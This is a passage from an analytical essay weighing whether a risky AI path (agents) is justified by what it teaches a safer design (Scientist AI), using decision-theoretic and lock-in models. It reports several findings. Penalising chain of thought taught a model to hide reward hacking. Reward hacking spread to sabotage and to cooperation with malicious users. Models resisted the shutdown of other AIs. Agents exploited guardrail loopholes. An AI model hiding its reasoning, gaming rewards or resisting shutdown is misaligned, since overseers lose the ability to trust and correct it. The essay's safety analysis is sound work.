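|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 (independent) | 0.30 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 0.30 (always together) | 0 | 0.63 | 0.43 |

The gain through B makes up for A's first-year loss only if the chance that both are harmful is above about 0.18, twice what it would be if the risks were independent, so a weak link between the risks is not enough.

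Even then, the gain is real only if B does something that A cannot. Once A has proved safe, it is worth 1 a year, compared with 3/7 for B, so a society that needed only one of them would stay with A and gain nothing from what it had learned about B. Running A to learn about B is also odd, because running B for a year would bring the same loss of 0.2 and settle completely whether B is safe. Running A first makes sense if B is not ready to run, which is roughly true of Scientist AI while a key step in preparing its data has no finished algorithm.

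A more awkward problem for the argument is that the whole gain comes from good news about A. If A proves harmful, B's risk rises from 0.3 to 2/3. People who make the argument from learning usually have the opposite case in mind, in which harm on the risky path teaches developers how to build the safer one. That requires finding a remedy as well as a hazard. Suppose that whoever discovers the harm in A can always remove it from B. B is then worth 1 a year even after bad news about A, which adds 0.9 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.27 to the gain. A remedy that worked less than five times in eight would add nothing, because B would still be too risky to adopt.

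### The more alike, the less clearly safer

In the last row of the table, society learns everything about B from a year of A. But B is then harmful whenever A is, so it cannot be the safer path. B is not safer in any row, since both paths start with a risk of 0.3. Giving B a lower starting risk does not fix the example. At 0.2, a year of B is worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so society can adopt B at once and learn about it by using it, without trying A.

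The argument that a risky path is justified by what it teaches a safer one faces a dilemma. The more alike the two paths are, the more lessons carry over, but the harder it is to maintain that one of them is safer.

A risky path, such as building agents, can share some parts with a safer one and differ in others. If a hazard comes from a part that only agents have, the safer path does not have the hazard and does not need the lesson. If it comes from a shared part, the lesson is valuable because the safer path has the same hazard and is more dangerous than its designers thought.

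Differences between AI systems can make one a better check on another. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether different safety strategies fail independently or together, because several layers of protection are much less useful if one fault defeats them all. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, raised the same concern when he interviewed Bengio in April 2026. He said that Anthropic seemed to be using its Mythos model to monitor itself. He thought a monitor built very differently would be more likely to flag trouble, even if it were less intelligent, and Bengio agreed. Scientist AI would be a good check on agents because it differs from them, but those differences also make studying agents a poor way to learn about Scientist AI's faults.

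### Penalising what a model writes

How much carries over in practice depends on what developers have found. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. Developers may be tempted to penalise a model when its reasoning mentions such a shortcut.

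Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the effect of doing so in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts rose in step with those features, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

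In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop, and it probably taught the model mostly to stop writing about shortcuts.

Other developers of reasoning models can use this lesson directly. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic has repeatedly done the same thing by mistake ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). It warns that such incidents can make the reasoning misleading, so that deliberate misbehaviour looks unintentional. It adds that if developers use these models to start off the reasoning of later ones, the later models could inherit some of the fault along with the useful parts.

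The lesson applies much less to Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, would earn no reward for completing tasks, so it could not use shortcuts to earn one. But LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio leads, also wants to use the Predictor as a guardrail for agents, where the lesson does apply. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent trained by reinforcement learning might find loopholes in a guardrail if the agent's training included data on what the guardrail had rejected before. The Google run is a reason to take this risk seriously, because penalizing visible signs of cheating made those signs less reliable.

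Google needed only a small experimental run to learn this, and did not have to release anything.

### A finding that carried over only in part

If lessons do not reliably carry over between similar models, they cannot be assumed to carry over to a different design. Anthropic trained models on coding tasks from its own production training, and the models learned to hack rewards. They then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. This looked like a more natural version of the misbehavior researchers had produced by training small models on bad advice.

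*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an attempt to reproduce the result with publicly available models, tasks and software. Reward hacking appeared consistently across a range of models and settings. The wider misbehaviour was severe in some tests, but it was not frequent or consistent across all of them. Both sets of experiments still used reinforcement learning to train language models on coding problems, so they were about as alike as two companies' products.

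In the reproduction, the researchers also found an effect that Anthropic's paper had not described. When they added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's outputs, a common way to keep training stable, the models still learned to hack, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. A developer who had learned from the Google run not to penalise the reasoning directly could still end up with misleading reasoning because of this other penalty. The general lesson is that written reasoning can stop matching what a model does for more than one reason, so developers need to check for this after each change to training.

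Methods of measurement may carry over better than findings. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark for it did not exist yet. Researchers can apply such a test to any model that reasons in writing, including older ones, whatever the results for any one model.

### What Scientist AI takes from language models

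Scientist AI is a harder and fairer test of premise 3 because its designers have explained what they would take from existing models and what they would leave. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI could use whatever network architecture works best, the usual technique for adjusting a network's parameters, and the same raw text as existing models. He also expects it to benefit from companies' work on memory and continual learning (updating a model as new information comes in).

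Scientist AI would differ from a language model in both the form of its training data and the goal of its training. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, developers would turn most text into records of who said what. They would record "The Earth is flat" as something somebody wrote, and the Predictor would separately estimate how likely it is to be true. They would enter a much smaller set of statements as plain facts, including proven theorems, scientific measurements and the outputs of computer programs. Bengio says that companies already train models to reason with such theorems and programs. In Scientist AI, these would mainly serve to teach the Predictor what a factual statement looks like. Users could then phrase questions about people or politics as factual statements and get an estimate of the truth, whereas a language model gives an answer that some person might have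 given.

Faults in mainstream models have strengthened the case for this design. LawZero cites a finding by Anthropic that training on text which mentions bad behaviour makes a model more likely to behave that way. Bengio draws a similar lesson from experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He finds this hard to explain by rewards but easy to explain as imitation of people, who protect others like themselves. If he is right, the hazard comes from human writing, which both paths use, and changing the form of the data might remedy it.

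This is the clearest example here of a shared hazard that people discovered on the risky path and can act on elsewhere. Still, the designers could have justified their treatment of data without that discovery. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, argue for the same treatment on the general grounds that people write for their own purposes and much of what they write is untrue. Evidence from existing models makes this good argument more convincing.

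The designers say they do not need feedback about consequences, since they would train the Predictor only on how well it explains past data. Fornasiere and colleagues call this consequence invariance and note that it rules out anything like standard reinforcement learning. Bengio wants to avoid such feedback because a system rewarded for long-run accuracy could gain by giving false answers now, if those answers led people to give it more computing power or made the world easier to predict. Companies have learned a lot about designing rewards for agents, but the Predictor's builders therefore have little use for that knowledge.

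Agents could still supply data for Scientist AI, which Bengio would train on records of what agents did and what happened next. These records could come from any agent. Wide use of agents produces a great many such records, and these would be difficult to replace in full, though a developer could get some from simulated tasks or closely supervised agents.

Reusing the models themselves is more doubtful. Continuing to train an existing model with the new data and goal would be much cheaper, but Bengio says that his mathematical guarantees would no longer hold, because they require training from scratch. He suggests starting from a model that has not yet been through reinforcement learning, but says that even such a model has already picked up unwanted goals from imitating human text. Existing models also make the results harder to measure. LawZero found that most of the freely available models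 it tried lost points on standard benchmarks after a little further training on anything, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. A lower score therefore doesn't show that the new method has made a model less capable.

If governments had stopped AI agents before companies began to sell them, Scientist AI would still have the network architecture and the text, which both predate today's agents. It would lack the agents' records, some evidence about faults, and whatever improvements in memory and continual learning companies made only because they wanted better agents. Scientist AI mostly borrows knowledge of how to build capable systems, whereas the argument from learning is about information on harm and safety.

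The designers of a safer approach may come to need more from agents than they first expected. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues presented Scientist AI as an alternative to agents. By April 2026, Bengio was also planning an agent based on the Predictor, because of market demand for agents. The system would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action was to achieve the user's goal and how likely it was to cause harm. One network would make both estimates, and developers would train it so that the part choosing actions did not exploit cases where the part estimating harm was uncertain. Bengio says that, by the same kind of mathematics, this agent would have a vanishingly small chance of pursuing difficult, harmful goals of its own.

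Evidence about how agents find loopholes would be much more relevant to this version than to a system that only answers questions. Because this version would act in the world as other agents do, it would also be harder to judge it safer from its behavior alone. That judgment would depend on the mathematics and on how well a real system met the conditions the mathematics requires. Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be so solid in practice.

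### Designs that rest on proof

Some researchers want stronger guarantees than LawZero offers. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" that would prove a device or program safe enough for certain uses. The proofs would then be checked without AI. The paper objects to Scientist AI's reliance on neural networks, even in the short term, because nobody can prove general results about such a network without a workable theory of what it has learned, and no such theory exists. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, most attempts at safety by design either avoid neural networks or add assumptions that depart significantly from how developers train leading models.

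Even these designs could benefit from proofs written by agents. They seem to have the least to gain from agents because they avoid neural networks, so lessons about how networks respond to rewards matter little to them. But a sound checker would reject a flawed proof even if a dishonest frontier model wrote it, so people can check the proof without trusting the model. Fornasiere and colleagues rely on a similar separation inside Scientist AI, where one component may propose misleading explanations because a neutral one judges them. This approach avoids the dilemma, at least for results that are hard to produce but easy to check, because a safer system can use the risky system's work without copying its design.

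Proof doesn't work for everything, because a proof that a device is safe in the world depends on a description of the world. *AI and World Models* accepts this for both Engineer AI and Scientist AI. Even a flawless proof offers no protection if the description leaves out the thing that goes wrong. Somebody also has to define harm. Bengio thinks it is essentially impossible to write a formula for harm in matters involving people and society, so he would have Scientist AI estimate harm from descriptions in ordinary language. When a description has several possible meanings, the AI's estimate should become less certain, which would probably lead it to refuse the request.

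Evidence from real use could help here. A record of how people were harmed while using agents can expose a gap in a description of the world or a bad definition of harm. These facts are about people and institutions more than any type of AI, so designers of very different systems can use them. Lessons about the social effects that are hardest to measure in a laboratory, such as changes in how students learn, are also among the most likely to carry over between designs. This evidence supports premise 3 better than most findings about the inner workings of agents can.

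### When safety work helps the risky path

Lessons from the safer path can also make the risky one more attractive. An agent that follows instructions more reliably is safer and also worth more to customers. Even LawZero's own work could have this effect. Bengio hopes that companies will add the Predictor to their agents as a guardrail, which would reduce the danger somewhat and allow time to build the more ambitious version. But with that guardrail in place, a company could decide to give its agents jobs that it now considers too risky.

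Wiblin argued for working on existing models with a hypothetical example in which current practice carries a 50 per cent chance of disaster and fixing the worst faults reduces it to 10 per cent. The fixes would remove 40 percentage points of risk, four times as much as a perfect design could then remove. Bengio replied that people should try both approaches. Wiblin's calculation assumes that companies would go ahead at 50 per cent. If they would have stopped at 50 per cent but will accept 10, the safety work has created a 10 per cent risk that nobody would otherwise have faced.

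The same thing can happen in the worked example if the developer gets the whole benefit but bears only half the damage. The developer will deploy a system if its probability of harm is below 0.5, but society would want it deployed only below 0.25. Suppose safety researchers reduce that probability from 0.6 to 0.4. The developer had been holding the system back, so nobody was hurt, but now releases it, and society loses an average of 0.6 a year (1 − 1.6 = −0.6). If the researchers had reduced the probability to 0.2, society would have gained an average of 0.2 a year.

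A remedy that only appears to work is worse. Suppose the developer penalises a model for mentioning shortcuts, sees fewer mentions and concludes that the probability of harm has fallen to 0.4 when it is still 0.6. The developer then releases the system, with an expected loss of 1.4 a year. Google's figures show how a developer could make this mistake in good faith.

There is still reason to make existing agents safer. If a developer would release a system with a 0.45 probability of harm anyway, reducing that probability to 0.3 cuts society's expected loss from 0.8 to 0.2 a year. Companies already sell agents, so this case is more realistic for the systems now in use. The objection is stronger for systems that companies are still holding back and for uses they do not yet allow.

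It also matters which path gains more from a given lesson. Developers of agents can use nearly everything that researchers discover about reward hacking, misleading reasoning and attacks on outsiders. Developers of a system that only answers questions can use some of it, mainly what concerns human text, testing methods and the effects of AI on society. In this case, then, what people learn from agents will mostly help them build better agents. An advocate of tolerating the risky path can fairly count that as a benefit if agents are going to exist anyway, but it is different from the claimed benefit of helping people develop the safer system.

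## How irreversible harm changes the value of learning

In the worked examples with *b* at 1, *d* at 4 and β at 0.9, a year of full use was worthwhile at *p* = 0.3 only because people could stop if the technology proved harmful. If they could not stop, the value over two years would fall from 0.43 to −0.38. Much of the argument from learning therefore depends on the first half of premise 4, that people can undo mistakes.

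### The value of keeping a choice open

When a step is irreversible and more information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value that a simple comparison of expected benefits and costs leaves out. Economists first worked this out for nature conservation. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between developing a natural area and preserving it. Development can't be undone, but a preserved area can still be developed later, when people may know more about what it is worth. Claude Henry published the same result in the same year.

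Suppose *p* is 0.2, the other numbers stay the same, and a laboratory will find out within a year whether the technology is harmful. People who adopt now will use it for both years, whatever the laboratory finds. Adopting now is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38 and never adopting is worth zero, so the simple comparison favours adopting. But people who wait will adopt in the second year only if the laboratory finds the technology harmless, which has a probability of 0.8. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, nearly twice as much as adopting now.

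*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) divides the value of waiting into two parts. People who wait can still adopt in the second year, which would be worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 even if they learned nothing. The other 0.54, which economists call the quasi-option value, comes from knowing the truth by then. People should adopt at once only if doing so is worth more than the two parts together.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, treat the 0.54 as a tax on development that would correct the decision of someone who ignored the coming information. They point out that the tax is never negative, but going ahead can still be right. At *p* = 0.1, adopting now is worth 1.14 and waiting is worth 0.81. Adoption is favoured whenever *p* is below 0.25 if the coming laboratory result is ignored, and below about 0.15 if it is taken into account.

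Both conditions must hold. If people could withdraw the technology, adopting now at *p* = 0.2 would be worth 0.92, and there would be no reason to wait for the laboratory results.

### When more learning does not mean more caution

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result covers all-or-nothing decisions and benefits that rise in proportion to use. It is less clear whether the result holds when people can choose any level of use and each extra unit is worth less than the last. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, review attempts to extend the result, starting with a 1980 paper by Larry Epstein. Epstein asked how much a slightly larger first step would add to later welfare, for each belief that people might hold by then. If that quantity is a concave function of their beliefs (its graph bends downwards), people who expect better information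 should take a smaller first step, and if it is convex, they should take a larger one.

Epstein's clearest exception concerns a person who spreads their wealth over three periods and, before the second, will learn something about the return on savings in the third. If they strongly prefer steady consumption, the prospect of this information makes them save less at the start, even though saving more would keep more options open. They expect to manage the later periods better once they know more, and they want to enjoy some of that gain now.

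In 2000, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich argued that, for small risks, learning calls for more caution only if a person's prudence (how strongly uncertainty makes them save) is more than twice their aversion to risk. Narain and colleagues reply that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, so caution may still be right when it fails. They regard exceptions as unusual and, based on simulations, attribute the savings exception to people's wish for steady consumption, whatever their attitude to risk. For AI, this exception matters only if people care a great deal about getting some of the benefits early, as well as about the total.

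I find a simpler exception more relevant.

Researchers may discover a remedy as well as a hazard. Suppose use is irreversible and *p* is 0.2 as before, but researchers are certain to have a remedy by the second year that prevents the damage without anyone giving up the technology. Adopting now is then worth 1.1 and waiting 0.9. If the remedy is not certain, adopting now is still better as long as the chance of finding it is above about 63 per cent. Advocates of toleration who expect research to produce remedies therefore have a better case than those who expect only warnings.

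Fisher and Hanemann agree with their critics that the case for some development is stronger if only development can produce the information, but they doubt that this is usually so. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the sea, but biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without felling the forest. They add that even when development is necessary, it matters how much is needed. A few exploratory wells may be enough to find out whether there is oil, and the need for that information would not justify a whole field of platforms.

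### Learning by use when use is permanent

Gans's model includes a version in which people learn only by using a technology and cannot reduce its use afterwards. They choose a level *x* in the first year, and in the second year they can expand but not retreat. As in the reversible version, a harmful technology shows itself with probability *x*. If people move to full use whenever they see no harm, the value over two years is:

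(*x* + β)(*b* − *pd*) + *pβx*(1 − *x*)(*d* − *b*)

The first part is the value of using the technology at level *x* and then in full, without learning anything. The second part is the gain from learning. With probability *px*, people discover the harm in time to avoid expanding use to the remaining 1 − *x*, which saves them *d* − *b* per unit. This gain is zero if people start with no use, since they learn nothing, or with full use, since they have no decision left to make. It is largest if they start at half of full use.

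With *b* at 1, *d* at 4 and β at 0.9, the best choices are as follows.

| Prior probability of harm | Best first-year use if reversible | Value | Best first-year use if irreversible | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 1.41 | 100% | 1.14 |
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.92 | 69% | 0.43 |
| 0.26 | 100% | 0.63 | 47% | 0.12 |
| 0.30 | 100% | 0.43 | 0% | 0 |

Learning by use can still be worthwhile when harm is irreversible. At *p* = 0.26, people who expected to learn nothing would never adopt, but the chance to learn makes it worth starting at 47 per cent. At *p* = 0.2, they would adopt in full if they expected to learn nothing, but the chance to learn makes them hold back almost a third. Gans draws the same general conclusion, that learning makes optimists more careful and pessimists more willing to try.

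Once *p* rises above about 0.286, however, the best first-year use drops from roughly 41 per cent to zero, because any use then has a negative expected value. Gans's January 2024 draft gives a higher cutoff of about 0.33, but that figure does not follow from the payoff in the same proof. At *p* = 0.3, a reversible technology would deserve a full trial, but an irreversible one should not be used at all.

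This version of the model fits better with Gans's preference for small experiments, and he accepted in Project Syndicate that AI's unintended consequences are likely to be hard to reverse. At *p* = 0.3, the closely observed trial at 10 per cent of full use, which has a 90 per cent chance of finding a harm, is worth 0.46 even if people can never withdraw that first 10 per cent. This is only slightly less than the 0.53 it was worth when they could. Laboratory testing that finds three-quarters of the harms is still worth 0.43, because it doesn't commit anyone to using the technology. Irreversibility therefore counts heavily against wide release, much less against small trials, and not at all against laboratory tests, provided nothing escapes from them.

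### Why adoption should be gradual

Acemoglu and Lensman extend the analysis over decades and across a whole economy. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, sectors that can return to the old technology do so, but some cannot and suffer the damage from then on.

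People learn simply by seeing time pass without a disaster. If *p* is the initial probability that a disaster will ever come, and λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, the probability after *t* peaceful years is:

*pe*^(−λ*t*) / (*pe*^(−λ*t*) + 1 − *p*)

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the probability *p* that a disaster is coming is 20 per cent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so its yearly rate λ is 0.05. When it arrives, half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back. At the start, a sector that switches to the new technology therefore has roughly a 0.5 per cent chance per year (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5) of a disaster that leaves it unable to switch back. It should switch only if the extra output this year is worth more than 0.5 per cent of the lasting loss.

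Sectors where the possible damage is small pass this test first, so adoption is gradual. It usually speeds up later because expected damage is proportional to the probability of disaster. When that probability falls from 20 to 18 per cent, few more sectors pass, but a fall from 4 to 2 per cent roughly doubles the damage that society can accept, so many more pass. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find in their *Online Appendix* that learning can instead make adoption start quickly and then slow down if sectors differ mainly in how useful the technology is to them.

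In the main example the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, the discount rate is 4 per cent, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent. Their equation gives these paths:

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still to come | Best level of use, 2.6% growth | Best level of use, 3.8% growth |
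|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The faster-improving technology is adopted earlier because it soon becomes much better than the old one. After about 22 years, though, society should be using less of it than it would of a slower-improving technology. Damage grows with the technology's quality, so a sector that cannot switch back faces larger losses when the technology improves faster. Faster growth also shifts more of the total benefit into the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses a smaller share of that benefit.

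This result depends on the assumption that damage grows as the technology improves. If damage stays fixed, faster growth justifies faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. Faster growth also speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output. Acemoglu and Lensman think that most of the dangers people fear from AI grow with its abilities, since a system that writes better can also produce better disinformation. The AISI scenarios support this view for misconduct by agents, because several stronger models attacked outsiders more often than weaker ones from the same company. The assumption is less plausible for honest mistakes, which a more capable system may make less often.

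The timetable is an illustration, not a forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20 per cent figure by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. The share of sectors that cannot switch back is also a guess. Lowering it from a half to a tenth in their equation, with growth at 2.6 per cent, brings full adoption forward from about year 43 to about year 22. Anyone who wants rapid adoption therefore has a reason to spend money on keeping AI easy to withdraw, for instance by maintaining the older systems it replaces.

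### Costly, permanent and final harm

People use "irreversible" for harms that have very different effects on learning. *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) distinguishes consequences that are difficult to put right from those that are impossible to put right. A school system that relies on chatbots could in principle return to its old methods, though Acemoglu and Lensman suspect this might be impossible in practice. If the technology can be withdrawn at a cost, the calculation can include that cost. The full trial at *p* = 0.3 remains worthwhile as long as withdrawal costs less than about 1.6, or just over a year and a half of the technology's benefits.

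Other harms are permanent but leave people able to learn from them. Fisher and Krutilla's main example is the extinction of species. They describe a wild relative of corn that botanists found on a Mexican mountainside due for development. Unlike farmed corn, it grows back every year, and a successful hybrid might save American farmers about 4 billion dollars a year in seed and ploughing. If developers had destroyed the plant first, nobody could have brought it back, but people could have used the experience to protect other places. Likewise, nothing can compensate people killed by an AI system, but the survivors can withdraw it. The trial at *p* = 0.3 would still be worthwhile if a harmful technology caused an additional permanent loss of up to about 1.4.

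In the earlier formula for a trial, evidence of harm was valuable because people could stop once they saw it. Human extinction would leave nobody to act on the evidence. People can learn from this kind of harm only if warnings come before it.

Even a very small chance of extinction can outweigh the value of what people learn. In the example of two linked paths, a year on path A brought a net gain of 0.07 through what it revealed about path B. Suppose that the year also carries some chance of extinction, which counts as a loss of 1,000. The gain then justifies a chance of at most 0.07 / 1,000, or 0.007 per cent. The survey that Acemoglu and Lensman cite put the median estimate of existential risk at about 10 per cent. If a single year on path A accounted for a thousandth of that risk, its share would be 0.01 per cent, which is more than the gain justifies.

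The figure of 1,000 is a value judgment. At a discount factor of 0.9, a benefit of 1 a year for ever is worth only 10, so someone who counted only the lost benefits of the technology would put the loss at 10 and accept a chance of 0.7 per cent. The loss might be far above 1,000 for someone who gave full weight to future generations. Acemoglu and Lensman describe a model by the economist Chad Jones in which AI speeds up growth but may cause extinction. Whether people should use AI in that model depends heavily on how much extra welfare they get from becoming richer. If they get little, almost no amount of growth makes up for the risk.

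Wildavsky accepted an exception to trial and error for catastrophes from which society could not recover, so its supporters and critics can agree on this limit. They can still disagree about whether agents pose such a risk and whether smaller failures would give enough warning. A developer who waits for small failures before taking precautions assumes that the first serious failure will also be small.

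### What a clean record proves

Suppose 1,000 societies, with no contact between them, adopt a technology that each year has a 10 per cent chance of destroying any society that uses it. After ten years, about 350 societies are left. A survey of only the surviving societies would find no accidents, but it would also find none if the technology were harmless and all 1,000 had survived. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a risk from a sample that excludes its victims.

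It is harder to decide what a single society should conclude from its own survival. If it began with *p* at 0.3, ten years without disaster should reduce the figure to about 0.13 under the ordinary rule for updating probabilities, because survival was much more likely if the technology was harmless. One can object that nobody would have survived a disaster to observe it, so any observation was bound to be favourable. The ordinary rule seems right for people who were alive before the trial and set their prior then, since they might have died. The objection is stronger when people look back at dangers that their ancestors had to escape for anyone to be alive today.

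The two sides can still agree about whether to run the trial, because people have to decide before they know whether they will survive, when the societies that would perish must be given full weight. The 350 survivors may have good reason to feel safer than they did, but their survival doesn't show that the gamble was a good one. Nor does the fact that past predictions of human extinction have all proved wrong, since anyone alive to check would find the same thing.

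Near misses are better evidence because people survive to report them. If the dangerous technology produced ten near misses for every catastrophe, a surviving society would expect to have seen about ten over the decade, so seeing none would be reassuring. This only works if people notice and record near misses. Anthropic's search of its own transcripts at first missed an intrusion from months earlier, so even a careful developer's count may be too low.

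### When waiting is irreversible too

Those who would tolerate risky development can reply that doing nothing may also be irreversible. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, makes the general point that a policy's benefits, as well as the money spent on it, may be impossible to recover. A delayed cure does not help people who die before it arrives, and an opportunity that exists this year may be gone by the next.

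The same calculation can include the risk that a year's delay closes off the technology for good. In the example at *p* = 0.2, waiting for the laboratory was worth 0.72 and adopting now was worth 0.38, so waiting remains better unless that risk exceeds about 47 per cent. It would take strong evidence to show that a short delay was so likely to become permanent.

The reply is stronger when the alternative carries its own catastrophic risk. Suppose a year on the risky path has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing extinction, but a year without it leaves people exposed to a 0.02 per cent chance of a fatal pandemic that the technology would have prevented. On these figures, refusing is more dangerous. The 0.007 per cent ceiling therefore applies to the risk the path adds compared with the best alternative, and it is a mistake to demand zero risk from AI while ignoring every other danger. But the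 advocate also has to show that the risky path would prevent the pandemic and that a safer one would not. A question-answering system that helped scientists design vaccines might provide much of the same protection.

Some irreversible harms from inaction are reasons to take protective measures but have no bearing on whether to tolerate a risky path. Gans worries that people will use AI to fake historical documents and images. He suggests storing authentic records now in a digital library, with timestamps that nobody can alter. If people wait, they may be unable to prove which records existed before convincing fakes became easy to make. They can set up the library whether or not agents are legal.

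## Lock-in and the division of research between paths

In the earlier examples, people stopped using a technology once they discovered it was harmful, and got nothing from it afterwards. Defenders of toleration expect society to apply the lessons of a harmful technology to a safer path. The second half of premise 4 concerns whether society can still do so. If nobody has worked on the safer path for ten years, it may be of little use when people need it.

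### How an early lead becomes permanent

In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur explained how a technology can take over a market without being the best. Many technologies have increasing returns, meaning they become more valuable as more people use them. Engineers learn from their use and improve them, and users benefit from having the same equipment as everyone else. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars have just arrived. Drivers don't care which side of the road they use as long as the others use the same one. A few chance events, such as a dog running into the road, may put most drivers on one side, and after that nobody gains by driving on the other.

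His formal model has two technologies, A and B, and two kinds of buyer who arrive in random order. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical version. At the start, half the buyers value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each technology's value then rises by 0.1 for every earlier buyer of that technology. At first everyone buys the technology they prefer, so the market shares fluctuate randomly. But once A is more than 20 buyers ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everyone buys A from then on. One technology or the other will eventually get such a lead by chance, on average after a little over 400 buyers.

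Neither technology is better overall in that version. In another version, all buyers have the same tastes. A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 0.1 each time someone buys it, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. Every buyer compares their current values and picks A. After 100 purchases, A is worth 20 to the next buyer and B, which nobody has bought, is still worth 4. If the first 100 buyers had chosen B, it would now be worth 34.

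Suppose a government notices the mistake and pays people to buy B, covering the gap until B can compete without help. The cost depends on when the payments start.

| When the government acts | First payment | Number of buyers it must pay | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 20 | 63 |
| After 50 purchases of A | 11 | 37 | 207 |
| After 100 purchases of A | 16 | 54 | 435 |

Waiting for 100 purchases makes the change about seven times as expensive. A subsidy of 5 would fail at any of these dates because it would not persuade even the first buyer. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily undo lock-in, and that people's expectations about what others will choose can make it worse. A society that learns by using A does its learning during those 100 purchases. The cost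 of learning therefore includes the rising cost of leaving A, which the earlier examples left out.

Lock-in can also outlast all the equipment that caused it. About half the world's railways have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because George Stephenson, who built some of the first, was used to that width from horse-drawn coal carts. The width outlasted his equipment because, as Puffert explains, track and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit whatever is still in use. So companies that replace their AI chips every few years do not necessarily get a fresh choice of path each time.

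### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is the standard example of a risky path that shut out safer ones. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Heavy-water reactors use water with a heavier form of hydrogen, and other designs use gas as the coolant. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate.

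Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the success of light-water reactors largely to their early adoption and heavy development. According to Gans's summary, heavy-water reactors at first had lower running costs and were probably safer, but the military chose light water for its submarines. Private companies then invested in the design that the submarine programme had already advanced, and light water improved while the alternatives fell behind. Canada was the exception and still uses heavy water.

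People did learn from the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but the main response, at least in the United States, was to stop building new reactors rather than build a safer kind. The country bore the risk of the first path without getting the benefits of a second, which is a much worse result than we would expect from the argument from learning. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that reliance on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, one type of light-water reactor became even more dominant in the market. The Chernobyl reactor was a different, Soviet design, so the accident gave buyers no particular reason to abandon light water.

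*Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) attributes this inertia to regulation as well as to commercial and institutional interests. Regulators write detailed safety rules for the design they know, so anyone with a new design has to satisfy rules that don't fit it or wait for new ones. Similarly, if AI regulators wrote all their tests for agents, a company with a question-answering system might find it harder to get approval than a company with an agent, even though the agent is riskier.

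The weak point in the reactor example is the claim that the other designs were better. Engineers have decades of experience with hundreds of light-water reactors but much less with most of the alternatives, and wide use might have exposed faults in those too.

### Do inferior technologies persist?

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis have long doubted that harmful lock-in is common. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* separates three cases that other writers conflate. In the first, an early choice lasts but does no harm. In the second, people make a reasonable choice, later discover that another would have been better, and find it too expensive to switch. In the third, they stay with an inferior technology even though they could have avoided it with what they knew at the time, or could still leave it at a profit. Only the third is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis knew of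 no convincing case of it.

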